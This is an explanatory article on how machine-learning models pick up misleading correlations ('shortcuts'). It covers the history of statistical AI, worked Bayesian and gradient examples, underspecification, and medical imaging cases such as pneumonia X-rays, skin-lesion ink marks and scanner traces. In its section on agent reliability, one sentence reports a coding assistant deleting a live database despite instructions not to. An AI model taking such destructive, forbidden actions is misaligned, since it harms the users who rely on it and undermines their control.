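# Dependability of AI systems built on data-driven shortcuts

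## The three shortcuts and the meaning of dependability

Most artificial intelligence (AI) in use today comes from machine learning. Engineers collect many examples of a task and run a procedure called training, which adjusts the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit the examples, so they don't have to write the rules for the task themselves. They call the resulting program a model. Spam filters, online translators, video recommendations and chatbots are all made this way. Machine learning costs less than the methods it replaced, largely because it skips three kinds of work that engineers used to consider unavoidable: finding out what causes what, producing data for the specific task, and asking people what they want.

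In *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2021 volume *Machines We Trust: Perspectives on Dependable AI*, Cristianini (2019) calls these omissions shortcuts, meaning design choices that let AI's builders skip an expensive step. Cristianini argues that the choices that made AI workable also produced its best-known troubles. If that is right, anyone who wants to depend on such a system, such as a hospital or lender, needs to know what its builders skipped and whether the omission matters for their use.

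### From rules to statistics

Early AI researchers expected to understand a skill before they built it. To make a machine translate, they would first discover how people produce language and then program those mechanisms. Cristianini compares this to space engineering, where designers start from known physical laws. Decades of such work produced no viable system for translation or vision.

The alternative took shape at IBM, where the information theorist Frederick Jelinek took over a new speech recognition group in 1972. The company had started the group, as Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls, out of worry that customers would run out of uses for computing power. Most teams in a parallel American government project matched sounds against templates and applied hand-written rules. Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel.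 Given a sound signal A, the recogniser searches for the word sequence W that gives the highest value of a product:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_{W} P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

Here P(A|W) is the probability that those words would produce that signal, and P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words. Neither needs a theory of grammar. The group estimated P(W) by counting how often each word followed the two words before it in a large body of text, with a correction for sequences that never appeared. A linguist on the team had promised to write a small grammar for estimating P(W) but did not do so.

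In 1987 the group applied almost the same formula to translation. It needed texts that said the same thing in two languages, and the Canadian parliament had them because the law requires it to keep its proceedings in both English and French. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, extracted about three million sentence pairs from these records. In a trial with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the system gave a reasonable translation for 48 percent of 73 new French sentences, though only 5 percent matched the official English version exactly. An anonymous referee for Coling, a computational linguistics conference, had objected to the idea in 1988, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science". Coling nevertheless included Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988), *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*, in that year's proceedings.

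*To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it* (Cristianini, 2023) repeats Jelinek's best-known remark from the period, that performance went up whenever he fired a linguist. His own history of the group is milder, and it shows that the pioneers of the statistical method still bought some data made to order. IBM paid the University of Lancaster to have people mark the grammatical structure of English sentences by hand, because Jelinek's team was sure that grammar would eventually help.

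Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all then at Google, set out the case for the method in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* in 2009. They argued that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. They pointed to a trillion-word collection of unfiltered web text, whose size in their view more than made up for its many errors. They also cited a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions, although the algorithm had not changed. One project that took the older route had spent 10,000 dollars per page to encode a chemistry textbook for machine reasoning.

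The year before, Chris Anderson had gone further in "The End of Theory", a *Wired* article that Cristianini quotes. He declared that "correlation is enough" and that scientists could stop looking for models. The Google evidence does not support so broad a claim, because it concerns tasks such as translation and speech transcription, where people have left vast records of the behaviour the machine should imitate. Scientists often want to know what would happen if somebody changed something, and a record of which things usually occur together may not contain the answer.

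### What the builders skipped

Two things are correlated when they tend to occur together, so knowing one helps predict the other. One causes the other when changing the first from outside would change the second. A falling barometer is correlated with a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. A causal model describes which variables produce which others, so it can also predict what happens when someone moves the needle. The first design shortcut is to do without a causal model. Cristianini's everyday example is auto-complete on a phone, which guesses the next word very well from patterns in text, without representing what the sender is trying to achieve.

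Learning from correlations without a model takes an enormous number of examples. Drug companies generate, curate and annotate their trial data at great cost. AI developers mostly avoided this expense by taking data "from the wild", meaning data that already existed as a by-product of something else. An online translator, for example, learns from documents that people had translated for other purposes. Cristianini's lecture slides, *AI Bias from the Wild*, illustrate the change in attitude with the advice a supervisor would give a student who wanted to build a face recogniser. In 1994 the supervisor would have told the student to find a model of the properties of faces and implement it. Twenty-five years later, the advice was to find ten million faces and train a network on them.

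Training also needs some definition of success. Many users find rating every result a chore and refuse to do it, so builders turned to a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. For example, a search engine can count a click as a sign that the result was relevant. Justin Boyan, Dayne Freitag and Thorsten Joachims made this choice in a 1996 paper that Cristianini cites. They argued that users see a detailed abstract of each result before they click, so the ones they choose are probably relevant. This assumption is sensible for a library-style search but weaker for a video site, where people click on things they would not have chosen on reflection.

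Cristianini argues that without machine learning, researchers would still be struggling to write rules that tell a cat from a dog. Without data from the wild, they would have had to pay for large collections before knowing whether the method worked. Without proxies, they would have depended on users who often cannot say what they want. The shortcuts made it possible to automate machine translation, speech recognition, object recognition and product recommendation, after the earlier approach had failed to do so.

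The history supports this, but it cannot show that explicit models would always have failed. The statistical approach also failed at first. Warren Weaver proposed it for translation in 1949, and researchers soon dropped it. Brown and colleagues attributed its early failure to weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, both of which were later overcome. Still, a company in 2000 had to compare the shortcuts with what rules could do then, and the shortcuts clearly worked better. Cristianini does not regret them, and treats the problems they postponed as an "ethical debt" that is now due.

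### Shortcuts that models learn

Machine learning researchers also use the word "shortcut" in a different sense. A learned shortcut is a rule a model has picked up that works on its training and test data but not in other conditions where the task is the same. Nobody chose the rule, and people often don't know the model uses it.

It can stay hidden because of how developers normally test. They split their data at random, train the model on one part (the training set), and test it on the rest (the test set) to check whether it can handle examples it has not seen before. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same source and the same conditions, and such test data are called in-distribution. Data from a different source or different conditions are out-of-distribution.

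*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on an in-distribution test, which used new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance fell to the level of random guessing, because it had been sorting the pictures by position instead of shape. The in-distribution test could not have revealed this, since sorting by either position or shape gives the right answers on those pictures.

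Position was linked to the answer only through the pictures the researchers happened to use. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a cue and the answer that holds in the collected data but does not come from the task itself. Such correlations are common in data from the wild. People photograph cows in pastures, so a network that detects grass will label most cow pictures correctly, and Geirhos and colleagues report that networks of the time failed on cows at the beach. A dataset built for the task could have included beaches. Collecting more data from the wild is a poor substitute, because a million more holiday photos would mostly show the same pastures.

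The missing causal model matters here too. In training, grass and the cow itself both predict the label "cow", and nothing in the procedure shows which one the label refers to. An ordinary classifier can rely on any feature that separates the categories in its training data. Proxies give a model another way to miss the intended goal, since a model rewarded for clicks can earn that reward by any means that raises clicks.

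An early example comes from the IBM translation work. Brown and colleagues found that their model gave the French word "bravo" a probability of 0.992 as the translation of the English "hear", and gave the ordinary verb, "entendre", only 0.005. This happened because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!". The figures are accurate for parliamentary debate but useless for translating "hear" in a conversation about a hearing aid.

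Design shortcuts give a model the opportunity to learn shortcuts, but whether it does also depends on other choices. Geirhos and colleagues made their star and moon pictures deliberately, so data made to order can contain a misleading cue too. They also note that a network whose structure ignores position could not have learned that shortcut from the same pictures.

### What engineers mean by dependable

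Computer engineers developed a vocabulary for dependability long before the current wave of AI. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a synthesis of work that began in 1980, defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The word "justifiably" is important because many people may trust a system that gives them no good grounds for it. Under a companion definition, a dependable system avoids failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Someone therefore has to decide what frequency and severity of failure are acceptable for each use.

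The definition has five attributes. For a program that reads hospital scans, availability means that it is ready when a radiologist needs it, and reliability means that it continues to give correct readings. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for patients or anyone else. Integrity means that nothing alters the system improperly, and maintainability means that engineers can repair and modify it. These attributes can conflict. For example, a program that shuts itself down whenever a scan looks odd is safer but less available.

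Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish between failures, errors and faults. A failure occurs when the service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Faults can lie dormant for years, and a learned shortcut fits this description, because the grass rule does no harm until the system is shown a cow on a beach. A service can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. Proxies carry this risk, because a recommender that maximises clicks may be doing what its builders specified.

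In this engineering vocabulary, trust means accepted dependence, but philosophers usually mean more by it. Politi (2022), in *One, none, one hundred thousand AIs*, a review of *Machines We Trust*, follows them in saying that people we trust may betray us, whereas a tool can only disappoint us. "Reliance" is the better word for acting on a system's output because we expect the system to perform, without crediting it with good will.

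The usual measure of a trained model is its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. Accuracy is part of the evidence for dependability, but it is an average over one set of conditions, which may change. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in which people use the system. A test set from the old conditions cannot measure the effect of this shift. External validation is an attempt to measure it by testing the finished model on data from a place or time that had no part in building the model.

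Accuracy also doesn't show how an AI system's mistakes are distributed across tasks. One measure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. It scores an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half. Its p is either 1 or 0 on each task, so it scores 1. A second agent that succeeds half of the time on every task scores 0. Both are 50 percent accurate, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first agent and can't predict when the second will succeed.

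Accuracy also does not distinguish a formatting slip from a disaster. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, which would count as one failed task in an accuracy score. They therefore measure safety separately, as the probability of a violation multiplied by its severity. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because good average behaviour would mask a rare catastrophe. Across 15 models and two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally. One could dispute that choice, but the point that a system can be accurate without being reliable does not depend on it.

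Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. A system that fails once in 3,300 cases has about a 5 percent chance of completing 10,000 test cases without a mistake. Most developers would consider that a large test, but a perfect score on it is far weaker evidence than the aviation standard requires.

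*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats a claim that an AI system is reliable as meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. The evidence holds only while those conditions and the system itself stay materially the same. A hospital that replaces its scanners or installs an updated model has to check which of its old test results still apply. Data from the wild often comes without a statement of conditions, because nobody chose the circumstances in which the examples arose or had a reason to record them.

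## How a model comes to rely on a misleading correlation

Training alone cannot determine which features matter. It only compares the model's outputs with the recorded answers, so a misleading cue that matches those answers lowers the error just as a genuine one does. Developers nevertheless rely on training to identify the features that matter when nobody has recorded the circumstances behind a set of examples.

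### What training measures

A neural network contains a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each part of the input affects the output. They start at random values. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network and uses a loss function to score how far the outputs are from the recorded answers. For each weight, it then calculates a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. The aim is to make the average loss over all n examples small:

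$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x is an input such as a scan, y is the recorded answer, f is the network, and ℓ is the loss on one example. For classification, developers usually choose cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 3.0 when it is 0.05.

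The formula contains only inputs and answers. It has no term for how a scan came to look the way it does, or for what would happen if someone altered part of the scan.

### When the misleading cue predicts better

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on patients of whom half have a disease. Each scan has two features. A real sign of the disease agrees with the diagnosis 85 percent of the time, meaning that it is present in 85 percent of sick patients and absent in 85 percent of healthy ones. A marker that the hospital prints on some scans agrees 95 percent of the time, perhaps because staff print it in the ward that treats the sickest patients. The two features are independent given the diagnosis, so whether the sign is right for a patient does not affect the chance that the marker is right. Out of 10,000 patients, the expected numbers are:

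| | Marker right | Marker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign right** | 8,075 | 425 |
| **Sign wrong** | 1,425 | 75 |

Let s be +1 if the sign is present and −1 if it is absent, and let m be the same for the marker. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of disease, which is the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{disease}\mid s,m)}{P(\text{no disease}\mid s,m)} = s\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} + m\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 1.73\,s + 2.94\,m$$

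The best classifier predicts disease when this total is positive. If the sign is present and the marker is absent, the total is 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21, so it predicts no disease. Because the marker has the larger weight, the classifier follows it whenever the two features disagree. Following the marker is the right policy for this hospital, because the marker is correct for 1,425 of the 1,850 patients on whom they disagree. The classifier is 95 percent accurate, the same as it would be with the marker alone. The sign changes only the classifier's confidence, which is 99 percent when the two features agree and 77 percent when they don't.

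Suppose a second hospital prints the same marker on a random half of its scans. The classifier would still follow the marker, so its accuracy would drop to 50 percent, while a classifier that used only the sign would still score 85 percent. Its average confidence, however, would fall only from 95 percent at the first hospital to 88 percent at the second. When the marker and the sign disagree, its confidence would be 77 percent, but it would be right only 15 percent of the time.

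In any new hospital, the classifier's accuracy equals the share of patients for whom the marker agrees with the diagnosis there. The break-even point is therefore 85 percent agreement. A hospital where the marker still agreed 90 percent of the time would do better to keep using it, and removing it would lower accuracy at the original hospital by ten percentage points. Exploiting a correlation without understanding it can therefore be reasonable, but this depends on knowing how the marker will behave in the new hospital, which cannot be learned from the training data.

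Training worked as intended here. A simple model trained on enough of these patients would arrive at the weights 1.73 and 2.94, and more patients from the same hospital would only make those figures more precise. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of problem a structural failure, because the most accurate predictor for the training conditions has to use the misleading cue. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that was not in the photograph, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse. But if a clinic used the network to help make the diagnosis, the doctors would not have drawn the marks yet.

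### Rules that pass the same test

In many tasks the genuine feature is enough. A photograph of a cow usually contains all the information needed to recognise the cow, so a network does not have to use the grass to get a high score. Several rules can then do equally well on the data. Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules into levels according to the tests they pass. Applied to their pictures of stars and moons, the levels look like this:

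| Kind of rule | Example | Training pictures | New pictures, same conditions | New pictures, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting solution | Memorise each training picture | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Learned shortcut | Sort by position, or count white pixels | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Intended solution | Sort by shape | Passes | Passes | Passes |

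Counting white pixels works because the moons are smaller than the stars. An ordinary in-distribution test catches the network that memorised its pictures, but it cannot separate the rules in the last two rows. A test under changed conditions can separate them only if it changes the feature that the shortcut uses. Moving the shapes would expose a network that sorts by position, but a network that counts white pixels would still pass unless the sizes also changed. So passing one out-of-distribution test does not prove that a model uses the intended rule.

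People also have to decide which rule they want a model to learn. When researchers showed standard neural networks a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, the networks classified it as an elephant. Texture is a real property of elephants, unlike their position in a picture, and it is a good guide for most photographs. The networks failed because they relied on texture and largely ignored shape.

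Animal researchers have met the same difficulty. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be telling apart subtly different wall colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. This apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for the smell. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that researchers likewise should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a learned shortcut would explain its score.

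### Why networks favour easy cues

If several rules fit the data, training tends to find one that is easy for the network to learn. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to several parts of the training process. With cross-entropy loss, a network tends to stop learning once it has a simple rule that predicts well. Gradient-based training also leans towards simple functions, and large steps favour patterns that many examples share. Which rules are easy depends on the network's structure and data, so a person might not notice an easy cue, such as the single pixel on which some networks base their decisions.

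A related effect, gradient starvation, occurs when a cue that the network has already learned leaves too little error for it to learn another. In the hospital example, if training uses cross-entropy and starts with both weights at zero, the model initially gives every answer a probability of 0.5. While the sign's weight is zero, the size of its gradient is 0.7 times the average probability that the model gives to the wrong answer, where 0.7 is the difference between how often the sign is right (85 percent) and wrong (15 percent). The sign's gradient therefore starts at 0.35. The marker's starts at 0.45, so its weight grows faster.

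If the marker's weight reaches 2.94 before the sign's weight changes, the average probability of the wrong answer falls to 0.095, and the gradient on the sign's weight falls to about 0.067, less than a fifth of its original size. The gradient shrinks because the marker already accounts for most cases, even though the sign is as informative as before.

In a model with two weights, this only causes a delay, and the sign's weight still reaches 1.73 if training continues long enough. The task is harder for a deep network, which doesn't receive the sign as an input and has to learn to compute it from pixels. A weak gradient may not achieve that before the developers stop training.

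*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on the order in which a network learns two cues. The network was trained on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, to tell digits below 5 from the rest. Colour was a misleading cue. The network learned colour quickly, and the digits became the dominant feature only later. The researchers measured its reliance on colour with pairs of images in which the two features conflict, such as two low digits in different colours. A network that sorts entirely by colour scores 1, and one that sorts entirely by digit scores 0.

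Adding random noise to the images increased reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the answer. Training on smaller batches of examples reduced this reliance. In Li and colleagues' mathematical analysis, training on the whole dataset at every step favours the easy cue, while the randomness of small batches favours the genuine feature. The proof assumes that separate parts of the network have already formed for the two features, which is a strong simplification of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

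The model could recover late in this experiment because the digit always indicates the correct answer. More training would not fix the hospital classifier, because the marker is the better predictor on its training data.

People can also use simplicity bias deliberately. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes "unlearnable examples", which are training images with added noise computed to make the loss easy to lower. Networks trained on them perform terribly on ordinary test images, and researchers believe this is because the noise supplies textures that are easier to learn than the objects. According to the paper, more data should generally help, except in collections with a consistent bias, such as similar backgrounds in every picture. A simple cue is less likely to suffice across a large collection, so the network has to combine more complicated features.

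When a model has very few training examples, a feature can seem to predict a category purely by chance. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with a category and appears in half of all photographs. It has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all five of a category's training photographs. Among 200 such independent features, about six would appear in all five. With 100 training photographs, the chance that even one of the 200 features would appear in all of them is negligible.

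Real photographs of a rare category are often even more alike than this, because people took them in similar places. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a picture from a rare category, speedboats, for which a network's decision depended largely on the ocean in the background. To measure the effect, they trained two networks on a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, one with equal numbers from each category and the other with few examples of some categories. They compared heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to each network's decisions. The two networks' maps were very similar for common categories but differed sharply for rare ones.

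This comparison uses the network trained on balanced data as a guide to where the object is, but that network may have learned shortcuts too. Still, the pattern suggests that average accuracy can be misleading, because a model can use sound rules for common cases and poor ones for rare cases, and the average mostly reflects the common cases.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

The rule a network adopts sometimes depends on accidents of training, not only on how easy the rule is to learn. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on an in-distribution test. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where many solutions are correct and the equations provide no basis for choosing one.

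Suppose we change the hospital example so that the sign and the marker agree for every patient in the data, meaning s always equals m. The model's score is then s times the sum of the two weights, so weights of 4 and 0 give the same outputs as weights of 0 and 4 on every training and test case. The gradients on the two weights are also identical at every step, so training raises both by the same amount and never changes the difference between them.

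Imagine two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. In run A, the sign's weight starts at 0.1 and the marker's at −0.1. In run B, these values are swapped. Both runs continue until the weights add up to 4:

| | Sign's weight | Marker's weight | Score when both are present | Score when only the sign is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run A** | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| **Run B** | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 | −0.2 |

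No test on data from the first hospital can distinguish these models. At a hospital where the sign and the marker don't always appear together, model A classifies by the sign and model B by the marker. A starting difference of 0.2 in either direction, which nobody chose, determines how the classifier treats every patient with only one of the two features.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in working deep learning systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from electronic health records. They trained models with the same structure on the same data and changed only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random steps. After checking that the models scored about equally well on an ordinary test set, they ran stress tests, which are designed to probe behaviour that an ordinary test does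 not cover.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses three kinds of stress test. A stratified test compares a model's performance across groups, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test changes the conditions in a known way, for example by adding noise to photographs or collecting images with a different instrument. A contrastive test alters one example at a time, such as by replacing a name in a sentence, and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

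In all of these areas, models that performed almost equally well on the ordinary test behaved differently under stress. Even models that differed only in their random seed could learn different shortcuts. This variation is important evidence against a structural failure, because if the data had forced every accurate model to use the same misleading cue, retraining with a new seed should have reproduced the same defect. For example, if ten retrained models all dropped from 95 to 50 percent accuracy at a new hospital, that would fit a structural failure. If their accuracy instead ranged from 55 to 90 percent, the data must have allowed both better and worse rules.

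A uniform drop across runs is harder to interpret, however, because simplicity bias can push every run towards the same easy cue even when the data would support a better rule. For example, shape perfectly distinguished the stars from the moons, but a standard network still learned position. Changing the seed can reveal underspecification, but a lack of variation between runs does not rule it out.

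The distinction affects whether a developer has to give up accuracy to remove a misleading cue. In a structural failure, removing the cue lowers accuracy under the original conditions, as it did for the first hospital. In an underspecified process, a model with a better rule may score just as well. D'Amour and colleagues report that steering training towards such rules need not reduce ordinary test accuracy. They recommend testing explicitly for any required behaviour that the ordinary test does not guarantee. Developers have to run those tests on the particular model that people will use, because retraining on the same data can produce a model with the same score but different behaviour.

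### Two networks and one physical signal

Such differences can come from a network's accidental starting values or from what it learned in earlier training. Redad Mehdi and collaborators at Case Western Reserve University studied the effect of earlier training in a paper published in *Communications Materials* on October 19, 2026. The task was to estimate the proportions of two crystal forms, alpha and beta, in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns. Crystals scatter X-rays most strongly at particular angles, which depend on how their atoms are arranged. The resulting bright features, called Bragg reflections, are the physical evidence of how much of each form the sample contains.

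The researchers compared two networks, IE and ISE. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* reports that both began with training on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. ISE was then also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. Finally, the researchers trained both networks on the same 250 experimental patterns. Both were highly accurate in conventional tests.

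The researchers then tested the networks' robustness and mapped the image regions that influenced their estimates. IE had been using background textures and pixel noise, while ISE had relied mainly on the Bragg reflections. Background noise can help predict composition if, for example, a laboratory measures similar samples in the same session, but it would stop helping as soon as the laboratory changed its routine or detector.

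The two networks differed in one stage of training, so the simulated patterns are probably why they learned different rules. Training on photographs may also have pushed IE towards texture, which is very useful for recognising everyday objects, and 250 patterns were apparently too few to correct this. The maps show where a network found its information but not how it used it, so they would be weaker evidence without the robustness tests, which supported the same conclusion. The result covers one alloy and one pair of networks.

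The simulated patterns are also an example of purpose-made data. A simulator places the reflections where physics requires them, so its patterns give the network some of the causal information that the photographs lack. Making such data takes care. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues used simulated patterns for the same alloy in an earlier paper, *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*. They start from the premise that training requires accurate parameters of the material sample, because these strongly affect a model's performance.

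## What scraped and second-hand data bring with them

Scraped and second-hand data contain traces of how people collected them, such as the make of the scanner, the camera settings or the reason someone took the picture. Nobody chose to include these traces, whereas someone who simulates an X-ray pattern controls what goes into it.

A model can use a trace as a cue if it can detect the trace in the input and the trace is linked to the recorded answer. A scanner may leave the same pattern of noise on every image it takes, but this does no harm if all the scanners are used on the same mix of patients. In second-hand data, ordinary decisions about whom to scan, what to photograph and how to label it often link traces to answers.

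### Pooling hospitals with different patients

When one hospital can't supply enough scans, researchers combine scans from several. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the risks of doing this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2 percent of those from NIH and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana.

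AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

The pooled score can exceed both of its parts because pooling adds easy comparisons. Roughly 92 percent of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and roughly 80 percent of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. It gets a pair right when the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, and it ties, which counts as half, when both are from the same hospital:

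$$0.92 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.92 \times 0.20 + 0.08 \times 0.80) = 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for this rule from the actual data. A network could easily apply it, since another network they trained identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

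To find out whether pneumonia networks exploited the difference, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent and changed only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
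| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network scored higher on test images from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on images from Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so those scores are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was relying on the hospital to predict pneumonia.

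Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their images apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent).

In 2020, several groups hurrying to detect COVID-19 took their positive and negative X-rays from entirely separate sources. This was an extreme case, because any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays that others had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH collection.

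The resulting network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, its predictions shifted far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They then tried a more careful design, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, but the network again did well only on data similar to its training data.

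Using data from a single source didn't guarantee a stable result in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024). The COVID-19 X-rays all came from one institution, but the model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set that covered a longer period.

More recent medical models still pick up where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7 percent accuracy from embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts an image. This doesn't prove that a model uses the information for diagnosis. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, compared 13 sets of image features and found that how clearly a set identified the scanner did not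 predict how well it worked on a new scanner.

Pritha and colleagues also found a trace left by their own software. They were grading liver scarring in 460 scans from three scanners. The program that cropped each scan to the liver missed the liver in 115 of them, and most of the measurements for those scans became zero. On two of the scanners, 80 percent of the affected patients had cirrhosis, the most severe scarring, compared with 52 percent of all patients. On the third scanner, none of the affected patients had it.

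A model trained on the first two scanners could therefore learn to treat zeros as a sign of cirrhosis. Its AUC for cirrhosis on the third scanner was 0.171, meaning it usually scored patients without cirrhosis above patients with it. When the training data came from all three scanners, the AUC on the third was 0.726, high enough that nobody would have suspected an error.

### Recording some things and not others

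People seldom record things at random. Public X-ray collections often come from single hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that MIMIC-CXR, a widely used set from Boston, over-represents patients in intensive care. A doctor's suspicions can also affect what appears in a picture, as with the ink marks around skin lesions.

In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues published a test of these ink marks in *JAMA Dermatology*, using a commercial network and 130 lesions. The network wrongly flagged 16 percent of harmless moles as melanoma when the moles were unmarked and 54 percent when they were marked. Cropping out the ink reduced the figure to about 3 percent, which is good evidence that the ink caused the false alarms.

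Winkler's group later tested the rulers that doctors photograph beside a lesion to show its size. In an abstract reposted by Physician's Weekly, they report that four of the rulers they superimposed on images cut the network's specificity to between 0 and 43.9 percent. Specificity is the share of harmless lesions correctly identified as harmless, so at 0 percent the network called every harmless lesion cancerous. The network still caught most cancers, so counting only missed cancers would not have revealed the problem.

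A ruler in a picture can also reveal which clinic took it. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a collection that combined images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The cancer clinic often used rulers to track growth, and its camera differed in quality from the general clinic's. When a patient later photographs a mole with a phone, the picture lacks both the ruler and the cancer clinic's camera quality.

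Medical images can also show traces of treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. In an older study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. Patients without drains most need a diagnosis, because nobody has treated them yet.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model trained on images and medical reports, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. It is too early to conclude that newer models have solved the problem, because when the researchers checked five images of patients without a collapsed lung that an automatic process had labelled "no drain", they found drains in three.

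The same kind of link exists in ordinary web photographs, although people cannot see it. Photographers tend to use longer lenses for football than for plots of land, and different exposure times for birds than for kitchens. These settings and JPEG compression leave faint patterns in the pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied how these patterns affect vision encoders, the networks that turn images into numbers for other AI systems to use.

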